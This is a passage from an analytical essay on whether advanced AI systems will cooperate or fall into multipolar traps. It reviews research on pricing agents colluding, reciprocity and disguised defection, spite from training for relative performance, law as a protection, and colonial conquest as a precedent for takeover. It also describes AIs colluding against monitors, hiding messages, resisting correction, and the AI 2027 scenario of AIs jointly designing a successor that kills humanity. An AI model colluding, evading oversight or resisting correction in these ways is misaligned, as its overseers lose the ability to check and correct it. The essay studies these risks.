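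Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of models set prices for competing firms. The instructions asked for long-term profit and did not mention collusion, retaliation or the kind of competitor the model faced, yet the models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. With one prompt, profits came close to what a monopolist would have earned. A second prompt, which mentioned that lower prices could increase sales, led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level.

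The models' written reasoning often included concerns about a price war. To test whether these concerns affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point, replaced a model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. The model then charged substantially more. In an August 2026 version of the paper, they report that GPT-5.2 also kept prices high, so greater capability had not removed the effect. They also cite a study of human managers in which those with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while the others started more price wars and earned less.

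High prices are not inevitable, however. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found prices elevated by 22 percent when two patient copies of DeepSeek-R1 competed, and by 57 percent for another model. Collusion was generally weaker between different agents, although a large model and a small one could sustain it if the small one followed the large one's lead. Explicitly instructing agents not to collude lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to the sellers' costs and below the competitive equilibrium.

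How a seller sets up its agent also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market like the one with two shops, where most conventional learning programs end up charging close to cost. Language models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high when they played each other. Models that saw only summaries of their own profits, and chose a range of prices to draw from over many rounds, moved towards competitive prices.

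When Bichler and colleagues paired the two kinds of agent, one often held its price high while the other charged slightly less and took the customers. The first then briefly cut its price to win some back, and raised it again. Both sellers could keep their prices above cost this way without settling on a fixed price. A regulator who examined only the model and its prompt could miss this pattern, because the outcome also depends on what the agent can see and how often it acts.

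### Rules, intelligence and disposition

Much of the cooperation in these experiments came from the rules. Every model in *CoopEval* scored at least 40 points higher with contracts than without any arrangement, and pricing agents can collude or compete depending on how they are set up.

Intelligence matters because agents have to recognise what the rules make possible. GPT-4o was the most cooperative model when there was no arrangement, but the least successful with mediators and contracts. Better reasoning therefore seems to make agents choose more reliably whichever of cooperation or defection benefits them. But Gemini 3 Flash did about as well without reasoning as with it, so simple arrangements may not require much deliberation.

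An agent's disposition matters most when the rules allow several stable outcomes. When agents interact repeatedly or can build reputations, the outcome depends heavily on whether they start by cooperating, which the payoffs don't determine. Disposition matters much less under a good contract, because cooperating is the best choice even for an agent that expects its partners to defect.

The models wrote all the contracts themselves, which is encouraging for the optimists, but they did not have to enforce them. The experimenters' software collected every payment, carried out the mediators' promises and ran each program exactly as submitted. Two AIs from rival states would have to build such an enforcement system and agree to trust it, and none of these experiments tests whether they could. The pricing agents did not need one because each could see the other's prices and respond the next day.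 AIs may therefore cooperate most easily where cheating is visible and quickly punished, including in markets where people would prefer them to compete.

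## Will training and competition produce AIs that cooperate?

Developers may not build AIs that are able to cooperate, and such AIs may not survive competition. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated populations of language models with no special arrangement to support cooperation, the more cooperative models died out. Adding contracts or mediators brought nearly full cooperation. Outside the simulations, developers, customers and rival AIs will decide which AIs last, and nobody has designed that competition to reward cooperation.

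### Does cooperation pay?

Dai expects competition to favour AIs that coordinate well, but only if the AIs have some way to ensure that cooperation is mutual. He stated this condition in reply to critics who raised the problem of free riders.

Much depends on those means. Suppose some agents always cooperate and the rest always defect. They meet in random pairs, play the Prisoner's Dilemma once with the usual payoffs, and leave copies in proportion to what they earn. The defectors always earn more, so even if cooperators start at 99 percent of the population, they are a minority after nine generations.

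Reciprocators can tell in advance whether a partner will cooperate, and they defect if it won't. If they replace the cooperators and make up a share *x* of the population, each earns 3 from other reciprocators and 1 from defectors, or 1 + 2*x* on average, while a defector earns 1 from everybody. Reciprocators therefore spread from any starting share, but slowly while they are rare, because they seldom meet each other. Starting from 1 percent, they need about 55 generations to reach half the population, but only five more to reach 99 percent.

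Suppose next that checking a partner lowers the checker's payoff by 0.2 per meeting. Reciprocators then spread only if they already make up more than 10 percent of the population. Copies of one popular AI model might start above that level, but a newcomer with a better method of checking might not.

Defectors may also learn to pass for reciprocators. If the disguise works with probability *m*, a defector surrounded by reciprocators earns 5*m* + (1 − *m*) = 1 + 4*m*, while the reciprocators earn 3 from each other. The defector therefore does better than they do if the disguise works more than half the time. Even if it works only 30 percent of the time, reciprocators must make up more than about 27 percent of the population before their share can grow. So Dai's answer meets the objection only if AIs get better at detecting cheats at least as fast as they get better at cheating.

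Dai also concludes from his view that competition might favour AIs that people can't correct. If an AI lets its owner shut it down or change its goals, another AI can't count on a merger with it to last. The owner could join the agreement, but then the other AI would have to trust the owner.

### How many generations?

Some writers on AI risk expect superintelligent AIs to end this kind of selection by agreeing not to compete destructively. For them, the important question is how many generations of AIs will build other AIs before that happens. Until then, the AIs best at seizing resources and making successors like themselves will multiply, as the thriftier rats did on Alexander's island.

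One reply is that selection needn't change what AIs ultimately want. A patient AI can compete as hard as its rivals for now and pursue its own goals once it is secure. Pursuing a minor goal also puts an AI at very little disadvantage. If it spends a millionth of its resources on something useless in each generation, and its rivals spend nothing, its holdings take about 690,000 generations to fall by half relative to theirs. But early AIs may be neither patient nor consistent, and a goal that is a slight disadvantage when competition is mild could become a serious one in an all-out race.

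### Training in a world that doesn't respond

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the usual way of developing AI works against cooperation. A model learns to predict a fixed collection of text, then learns to score well with a fixed reward model, and then takes fixed tests. None of these reacts to what the model does. After release, the model interacts with people, institutions and other AIs that do react, but it was trained as if they didn't.

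They imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices to match the apparent demand. Every system works as designed, but hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty in restaurants that are supposedly full.

Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of optimisation self-undermining. Suppose a more aggressive booking system would win its users five extra tables if nobody reacted, but three groups react and each reaction loses those users two tables. Historical data would suggest a gain of five tables, but the users would end up with one fewer. The paper proves that certain conditions are sufficient for such a reversal, chiefly that other parties' reactions hurt the system by more than it gains directly. The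 conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so the proof doesn't establish how often real reactions are that strong.

The reversal also differs from a multipolar trap. A system that undermines itself performs worse, so its developer has a reason to fix it, but Steve in Alexander's lake example has no reason to switch his filter back on. The argument about equilibria is more relevant. Societies usually have several possible stable arrangements, and a powerful system that ignores everyone's reactions could tip them into a bad one that is hard to leave.

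Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a sufficiently intelligent AI could simply predict how people will react, because there is no data on responses to a system that doesn't yet exist, and because people also respond to the predictions. Traders who discover a pattern in share prices, for example, tend to erase it by exploiting it. The researchers add that even a perfect forecast would not give people a say in decisions that affect them. These are good reasons not to rely on prediction alone, but they don't show that an AI with ordinary training couldn't learn to negotiate, since the text it learns from is full of people negotiating.

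The paper contains no new experiments and draws its evidence from earlier work on recommendation algorithms that increase polarisation, automated traders in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, pricing programs that collude, and language models that retaliate unforgivingly in repeated games. These cases show that systems can produce bad results together, but not that training in isolation was the cause. Calvano's pricing programs, for instance, learned to overcharge customers by playing against each other. By contrast, the coding models that Chirra and colleagues tested coordinated well with strangers, though only in games where all the players shared the same reward.

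Trivedi and colleagues are more persuasive when they answer the claim that competition alone produces cooperation. They accept that competition can lead to cooperation if partners meet repeatedly, can identify each other and can punish cheats before they do too much damage. But a company can retrain an AI overnight or run it through a shell company, so its partners may not know whom they are dealing with. One experiment found that competition between groups made language-model agents more cooperative, but the agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with partners they could identify, so the conditions for cooperation were already in place.

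They recommend testing AIs against counterparties that learn and adapt, and designing AIs jointly with the rules and reputation systems around them. They also want developers to build tools that leave people able to make their own decisions. Adaptive tests are hard to design because each side tries to model the other's model of itself, and the tester has to decide how many levels of this to allow. Two scores are also comparable only if the counterparties were comparable.

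### Rewarding an AI for beating others

Training AIs among other agents can also make them less cooperative. Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, suggest that evolution may have given people vengefulness, aggression and spite because these traits helped in conflicts. They warn that training could produce the same traits in AIs if developers select AIs for how well they do relative to others.

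The Stag Hunt shows why. With the earlier payoffs (1 each for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting hare and −1.2 for hunting stag alone), a hunter who trusts their partner to hunt stag has no reason to switch to hare. But suppose each hunter is rewarded for the difference between their own payoff and the other's. If the other hunts stag, a hunter gets 0 for hunting stag and 1.2 for hunting hare. If the other hunts hare, a hunter gets −1.2 for hunting stag and 0 for hunting hare. Hare is now the better choice whatever the other does, even though the original game had almost no conflict in it.

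Such an agent will even lower its own payoff to hurt others. Suppose it can give up 1 unit to make one rival lose 3, and its reward is its own payoff minus the average payoff of its rivals. With one rival, its reward rises by 2. With two rivals it rises by 0.5, with three it stays the same, and with more it falls. Spite is therefore most rewarding when there are few rivals, and only a few companies build the most advanced AI. Developers select for relative performance when they keep whichever agent wins a tournament, and customers do the same when they always switch to the top-ranked model.

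Hammond and colleagues say that researchers have yet to test whether this happens in practice. They do describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at around 70 percent and declined, while Gemini agents were often below 60 percent. These models date from 2024, but the comparison suggests that the same selection process can produce different levels of cooperation depending on the agents' initial dispositions.

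Users select AIs as well, and they don't always reward the same thing. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a family of AI copies that share one policy, such as how often to send a document rather than withhold it. In each generation, one of the two actions is right, and the copies that chose the other leave no successors. Suppose sending is right in 90 generations out of 100. A family that always sends dies out the first time sending is wrong. If a fraction *f* of the copies send, the family's long-run growth depends on *f*⁹⁰(1 − *f*)¹⁰, which is largest when *f* is 0.9. In a test environment that rewards only finishing the task, the family that always sends would win. Developers who select AIs in such an environment could therefore eliminate restraint that people would sometimes have rewarded.

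### What does reinforcement learning spread?

Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earns above-average reward more common. If a model earns reward by cooperating, it may come to value cooperation, or it may learn to do whatever its grader seems to reward. An observer can't tell which has happened until the grader rewards something other than cooperation.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper does not study cooperation, but researchers could use its general framework to track a trait such as spite through a training run.

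*Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, presumably because thinking about reward is useful in every environment. Hammond and colleagues suggest exposing AIs to many kinds of partner to make them cooperative, but that variety might instead produce an AI that cooperates only where it expects a reward.

The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking during training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after this kind of training, but didn't find it.

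Developers can also train for good dispositions directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. So training can shape an AI's character fairly broadly. But an AI that treats people well may still bargain hard for its owner against another owner's AI, and its owner may want it to.

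### Harm that no single agent chooses

Andrew Critch, who worked out the theory of FairBots with limited computing power, thinks the character of individual AIs may not matter much. He worries about what he calls robust agent-agnostic processes, which continue in much the same way whoever fills the roles in them.

In his main example, companies replace their workers with AI and then their managers. The most automated companies grow fastest and trade more and more with each other, until their dealings are too quick and complicated for even their own boards to follow. They gradually use up resources that people need to survive. If one company's managers refuse to take part, a competitor takes its customers.

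Suppose cautious companies make up 90 percent of an economy and grow by 5 percent a year, while fully automated companies make up the rest and grow by 15 percent. After about 24 years, the automated companies make up half the economy, although no cautious company has changed its policy.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replies that this story works only if the AIs serve their owners badly. Shareholders don't want to die, and by the end of the story they can't collect their profits. AIs properly aligned with them would warn them of the danger and help them reach an agreement with other owners. Christiano thinks coordination among reasonably aligned AIs would be much like coordination among people. He also points out that the companies in the story give up some trustworthiness to get more capable AI, and that progress on alignment would let them give up less.

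Critch answers that companies will deploy AI as soon as it is reliable enough to give them an edge, without waiting until it is trustworthy enough to sustain worldwide cooperation. He says that people have to be good at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano agrees that better coordination would help, but warns that, like other improvements in human ability, it would also bring future problems sooner.

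The two positions are closer than they first appear, and much of the remaining disagreement is about enforcement. A loyal AI would tell each fish farmer that a binding pact is best for everyone. If no pact can be enforced, the same AI would tell him to switch off his filter. Christiano's reply also works best when the owners themselves are in danger. If the harm falls on other people, an AI loyal only to its owner has less reason to object.

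### One AI or many?

None of this would matter if a single AI took control of everything. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) considers that less likely than a lasting balance among several AIs. He expects diminishing returns to intelligence and physical limits on hardware to slow self-improvement, so rivals would catch up before a leader got too far ahead. The other AIs could also form a coalition against any AI that became too strong.

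Millidge sees an advantage in this, because people could learn from mistakes instead of having to align one all-powerful AI perfectly on the first attempt. The danger is that competition would erode the AIs' values or that the AIs would fail to coordinate. His coalitions face a collective action problem, since each member would rather leave the burden of restraining the leader to the others. If AIs can solve that problem, they may be able to solve other collective action problems.

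Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, also expects many AIs, but he thinks they will remain vulnerable to multipolar traps however intelligent they become. In his view, agents defect because of their incentives, and intelligence may only make them quicker to accept the argument for defection. He cites John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, who wanted the United States to bomb the Soviet Union as soon as possible. AIs with no interests of their own wouldn't help either, because the people who instruct them would still be in the trap.

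Goedecke sees two ways to avoid multipolar traps: there could be only one powerful AI, or all copies of a model could regard themselves as the same individual. He expects neither, because hardware limits how large a model can be but makes it cheap to run thousands of copies, and developers are trying to make each copy a better independent agent. Copies that trusted each other completely would also be vulnerable to an impostor.

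Goedecke finds support in the notes of an OpenAI agent that took part in a hacking incident in 2026. "Help peer, but our task doesn't benefit," the agent wrote, before reasoning that the group might find a route useful to everyone. Goedecke takes this as a bad sign because the agent looked for a selfish reason to help. But Dai's argument works even for selfish agents, as long as they can make cooperation mutual, and one note is weak evidence of how agents behave in general. Goedecke also leaves out a third way, in which AIs with separate interests bind themselves to agreements.

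### What would change their minds?

Dai's view would be hard to defend if AI agents that could verify their partners earned no more than agents that couldn't, or if cheaters usually passed the checks. His critics would have to reconsider if agents from rival companies kept agreements even when they could have profited by breaking them.

Trivedi and colleagues would have less reason to worry if models trained in the usual way still performed well after customers, competitors and regulators had time to react. Researchers could test the claim about isolation more directly by training one copy of a model alone and another among partners that adapt, then comparing how much both sides gain when each copy deals with strangers. They could test for spite similarly, by rewarding one copy for its own payoff and the other for its lead over its rivals. If the second copy still cooperated with a trustworthy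 partner in a stag hunt after training, that would count against the warning about relative performance.

A case in which aligned AIs warned competing owners about a shared danger could test both Critch's and Christiano's views. If the owners then made an agreement and kept it, Critch's process would be less robust than he thinks. If they understood the warning but carried on because none could trust the others, Christiano would have to accept that loyal advice isn't enough. The leaders of AI companies already describe a danger of this kind while they continue to race, which looks more like what Critch predicts. But AIs have played no known part in their negotiations, so Christiano's remedy hasn't been tested yet.

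Millidge would have to revise his forecast if one developer's lead kept growing while the others failed to unite against it. It would count against Goedecke's view if AIs with different owners escaped a trap by making a deal, without merging or coming to see themselves as one agent.

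## What would AI cooperation or conflict mean for people?

If advanced AIs escape multipolar traps by making a deal, people may not be part of it. Cooperation benefits those who take part, but Dafoe pointed out to 80,000 Hours that it can harm anyone outside the group, as when criminals work together or students help each other cheat in exams.

How people fare therefore depends on whether AIs cooperate with each other and, if they do, whether anyone represents people's interests. Loyal AIs could bargain for people, or people could hold legal rights that AIs have their own reasons to respect.

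| Do AIs cooperate? | Does anyone represent people? | Possible result | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | AIs settle disputes peacefully and people share the gains | Loyal AIs or lasting legal rights, and agreements that rivals can check |
| Yes | No | AIs divide the world among themselves | AIs with their own goals that can make deals without people |
| No | Yes | Each AI faithfully serves its side in a race or war | Loyal AIs, but no deal that both sides accept and trust |
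| No | No | AIs fight over resources that people need, or people play them off against each other | AIs with their own goals that can't trust one another |

Reality could easily be a mixture, because an AI that is loyal to its owner may represent nobody else.

### When AIs fail to cooperate

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* divides failures in groups of AIs into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens between AIs with the same goal. In one experiment, the researchers trained one model to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2.

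Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AIs get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict, where AIs have different goals, and collusion, where AIs cooperate when people want them to compete. More capable AIs could make both worse. Testing AIs one at a time won't reveal these problems. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that some hazards are absent when an agent operates alone.

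Dafoe worries most about conflict between great powers whose AIs serve them faithfully. Hammond and colleagues describe a study in which language models controlled eight nations in a simulation. All five models tested escalated conflicts in some way, even from a neutral start. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, but speed would be a problem with better ones too. Wiblin pointed out that a contest of threats that takes human leaders weeks could be over in minutes if AIs ran both sides' armed forces.

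Keeping a person in charge may not be enough. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The system's operators had a minute to override it but trusted it instead.

Some writers on AI safety think people could benefit from AIs' failure to cooperate. They argue that AIs that don't share people's goals probably don't share each other's either, so people could reward them for reporting one another. Many existing safety methods already use one AI to check another. Suppose three overseers each miss 10 percent of a model's attempts to cheat. If their mistakes are independent, one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. If they are copies that make the same mistakes, one in ten does, and if they collude with the model, every attempt does.

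### Would AIs keep laws that protect people?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could be safe among AIs that don't care about them. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living with vastly more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees don't need to share the locals' values or have useful skills, as long as the locals respect their property. If AIs used the same law among themselves as with people, people could live well on their investments. If people kept 1 percent of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, they would own ten times as much as they do now.

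This hope depends on how AIs gain power. Hanson writes in *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers* that robots need to become powerful gradually and peacefully, respecting the shared law at each step. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he recommends that people and robots live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include both.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on LessWrong, suggests why powerful AIs might obey a law that protects the weak even if they had no goodwill. It describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever some members attack others. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit members who hold most of the group's power without being reported. The robbery would also set a precedent, so those who joined in might be the next victims.

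Suppose ten equally powerful AIs each own 9.9 percent of the world's wealth and people own the other 1 percent. If the AIs robbed people and split the proceeds equally, each would own 10 percent. But suppose nine of the AIs would then rob the tenth, and nobody knows in advance which one that will be. Each AI would have a 90 percent chance of ending up with 11.1 percent and a 10 percent chance of ending up with nothing.

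An AI that values wealth at its square root would leave people alone, because a 90 percent chance of an 11.1 percent share is worth less to it (0.9 × √11.1, or about 3.0) than a certain 9.9 percent (√9.9, or about 3.15). An AI that values every unit of wealth equally would rob them, since its average share would rise from 9.9 to 10 percent, unless the robberies destroyed more than 1 percent of the world's wealth. The precedent therefore deters cautious AIs much more than it deters the gamblers that Dafoe worries about.

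The post also warns that a clear line between people and AIs would weaken this protection. Each AI could guess that the others would take the AIs' side, so they wouldn't need to risk conspiring. Robbing people would also look like a special case, so AIs would have little reason to fear being robbed next. The post therefore suggests that people would be safer among many different kinds of robots and human-robot combinations, all under the same laws.

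Dai raises a more basic objection in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, arguing that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves. The laws that protected people would then lose the support Hanson was counting on, so working to preserve them would probably be futile.

AIs might lose interest in law even without merging. The University of Oxford's lecture announcement *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) points out that rules help people work around their limited memory, favouritism and difficulty coordinating large groups. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law.

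Critics of Dai's argument expect AIs to become better at coordinating only gradually. They think people may hand over control when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than people are, and that smarter successors could then deal with the danger of a perfectly united group. This assumes that a solution will still exist after people have given up control. The critics also argue that even a very powerful AI might prefer trade to war, because war is wasteful and people would pose little threat to it. But an AI that hoped to use the resources of other planets might consider the losses from a war on Earth small, and people could still threaten it by building a rival AI.

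Dai's argument weakens the case for relying on AIs' need for law to protect people, but it doesn't rule out other protections. If some of the merging AIs were loyal to people, they could insist that the successor give weight to human interests. People would then need representatives in the negotiations before the merger.

### The colonial analogies

Those who doubt Hanson's hope often compare people to the victims of European colonialism. They imagine a Native American leader who notices that European nations have treaties with each other and expects the same treaties to protect his tribe. The European powers fought each other for centuries, yet they divided most of Africa fairly peacefully. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, they agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part.

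In another version, a tribe tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but they know each other's history and meet far more often than either meets the tribe. Each soon learns what the tribe has offered the other, and they make a deal that is better for both of them. The tribe loses because it can't make a counter-offer. AIs that could exchange millions of words while a person read one page would have a similar advantage over people.

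Conquest often required less coordination among the conquerors than these stories suggest. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, published by AI Impacts, reports that Hernán Cortés made the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. The Spanish had also fought among themselves. The governor of Cuba had sent an army to arrest Cortés, who defeated it and recruited many of its soldiers. Smallpox also killed many people on all sides.

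Cortés relied more on divisions among the people he was conquering than on unity among the conquerors, and the Spanish later betrayed their native allies. This makes the analogy more worrying, because AIs might not need to solve their own coordination problems before taking power. Each could find allies among rival countries and companies. The analogy also suggests that people could defend themselves by refusing to help an AI defeat their human rivals. But this defence faces its own multipolar trap, since each group would gain an advantage by accepting the AI's help.

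Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, chose three conquests that succeeded, so they don't show how often such attempts fail. The situations also differ because people design AIs and own the computers they run on, whereas the Aztecs had no influence over how the Spanish were raised. Some AIs may also faithfully represent people.

But representation helps only if somebody can enforce what the representatives win. In 1542, after lobbying by the friar Bartolomé de las Casas, the Spanish Crown banned the enslavement of native people in its colonies and limited settlers' power over them. Settlers in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce the new laws, and the Crown withdrew some of them.

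Fearon's theory of war gives a rough idea of how much people's share would depend on their side's power. Suppose AIs loyal to people would win a war against the other AIs a third of the time, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of whatever they were fighting over by going to war. Both sides would then prefer any deal that gave people's side between 23 and 43 percent to a war. If the loyal AIs had no chance of winning, that range would fall to between 0 and 10 percent. The other AIs might give people's side a little to avoid a war, but they could also offer nothing.

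### Delegates that keep secrets

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that AIs could help people reach agreements that they can't reach now. To protect each side's private information, he suggested putting two AI delegates in a sealed box where they can talk freely. They would send out only a proposed deal or a report that they found none. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a similar environment.

However, the terms of a deal can still reveal private information. Suppose a seller would accept as little as 60 and a buyer would pay up to 100. If both know that their delegates always agree on the midpoint, a seller who gets 80 can work out that the buyer would have paid 100. The delegates could reveal less by picking a random price between the two limits.

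A delegate might also bluff inside the box, since each party wants its delegate to get as much as possible, so the delegates need some way to verify each other's claims. Both parties also have to trust the box and their own delegates, and everyone affected by the deal needs a delegate. Hammond and colleagues warn of "agentic inequality", in which some people have much better AI agents than others, and suggest that governments could subsidise access.

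### Mediators that both sides trust

Alternatively, both sides could tell an AI mediator their goals, their resources and what they would do without a deal, and it would propose a solution. Wiblin pointed out that people could test the same model on many earlier disputes to see whether it was fair, which they can't do with a human judge. These tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way when the stakes are much higher, and if nobody has planted a hidden trigger in it.

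The parties may also lie to the mediator. If the mediator always proposes the midpoint, the seller might claim to need at least 85 while the buyer claims to have only 75. The mediator would then report that no deal was possible, and the two would miss out on a gain of 40. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general assumptions, no rules can completely avoid this problem if both parties can lie and walk away and nobody subsidises the trade. Dafoe therefore adds that the parties might prove their claims to the mediator.

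A mediator can also help people find out what they agree on. Dafoe cites Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", a language model that summarises a group's views on a political issue and drafts a statement that its members can support. The researchers found that it did this better than people hired for the same task. Such a statement is useful for setting a delegate's goals, but agreeing on it doesn't commit anyone to act on it.

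If AIs helped people agree in these ways, the benefits could go beyond avoiding war. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers goals, such as reducing suffering, that many groups share but each would rather leave to others. Suppose ten groups each control 10 units of resources. A group gets 1 unit of value from each unit it spends on its private goal, and 0.5 from each unit that anyone spends on the shared goal. If each group acts alone, it spends everything on its private goal and gets 10 units of value. If all ten agree to fund the shared goal, each gets 50.

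If a single group controlled all 100 units, it would spend them on its private goal, and the other nine groups would get nothing. Under most of the assumptions Forethought tested about what people value, both coordination and a wider distribution of power increased spending on shared goals. Forethought also warns that some shared goals could be worthless or cruel.

### Treaties that an AI enforces

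Agreements between rival states need enforcement as well as a fair mediator. Shulman proposes that both sides' AIs build and verify a third AI to provide that enforcement. Dafoe finds this the most compelling account of how AI could enforce such agreements.

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Lifland and others, American and Chinese AIs cooperate at people's expense. The two countries end their arms race by having their AIs design a successor, Consensus-1, which is officially meant to enforce the peace. Both countries then replace their existing AIs with it. But neither AI is loyal to its government. They have designed Consensus-1 to serve a compromise between their own goals, and it eventually kills humanity.

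In that story, the AIs cooperate successfully, and the governments believe the treaty represents their interests. The governments have checked that neither country is cheating the other, but not that the AIs are on their side. A treaty like this therefore requires people to have AIs they can trust before the negotiations begin, or a way of checking the successor that doesn't depend on the AIs that built it. People would also need to be able to inspect the computers the successor runs on, since a fair design doesn't help if somebody installs a different one.

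### Should people work on cooperative skill now?

Dafoe expects AIs to develop some cooperative skill anyway, but he wants researchers to work on it early so that AIs have more of it by the time they become powerful. He compares this to getting the seat belt sooner and makes the same argument for alignment work.

One could instead leave the problem to later AIs, which should be much better researchers than people. If they would solve it only a year later than people would, early work gains only that year. The year matters a great deal if it comes when AIs can already start a disastrous war but can't yet negotiate their way out of one, the danger Clifton describes. If AIs become good negotiators before they become dangerous, it matters much less.

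Early work could also do harm, because the skill that lets AIs settle a dispute could help them act together against people. AIs that are supposed to check each other could collude instead, which Dafoe considers probably one of the biggest downsides of his research programme. He wants researchers to investigate this risk, but still expects the programme's benefits to be greater than its harms. He compares cooperation to trade, which can hurt people whose former partners find better deals but eventually benefits almost everyone.

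As a possible counterexample, Wiblin pointed out that cooperation has made people richer but has also enabled factory farming, and that the animals can't negotiate. The history of human cooperation is encouraging mostly for those who could take part in it. If AIs can cooperate far better with each other than with people, people may be closer to the position of the animals. Dafoe acknowledged that this could be a cautionary tale.

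A sensible compromise is to work first on the skills that keep people involved. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving each AI agent a unique identifier, so that it can build a reputation, and developing ways to monitor agents without exposing private data. People could use both, whereas AIs that learned to hide messages in ordinary text, or to cooperate with their copies without communicating, could more easily leave people out.

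Other skills are harder to classify. A tool that lets two AIs verify each other's promises could support a treaty between their owners or help the AIs conspire against those owners. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites Idowu and colleagues, who call the difficulty of separating harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation the "boundary problem". Researchers could reduce the risk by making such tools readable to people as well as AIs, though this may become harder as AIs grow more capable.

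Human control also makes threats and promises less credible, because people can cancel them. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built an automated system called Perimeter to guarantee a nuclear response if its leaders were killed. Countries may similarly be tempted to remove people from important decisions to make their AIs' commitments more believable. Hammond and colleagues propose limiting where AIs can make binding commitments and designing AIs that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change.

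These choices are urgent because people may later lose the power to make them. People now decide which AIs to build, which laws apply to them and who has access to a good delegate. If AIs become much stronger, people will be in the position of the declining power in Fearon's model. They would need to secure their place in any agreement early, in a form that the AIs couldn't later undo. They might have to do so before anyone knows how to build AIs that can keep such an agreement.
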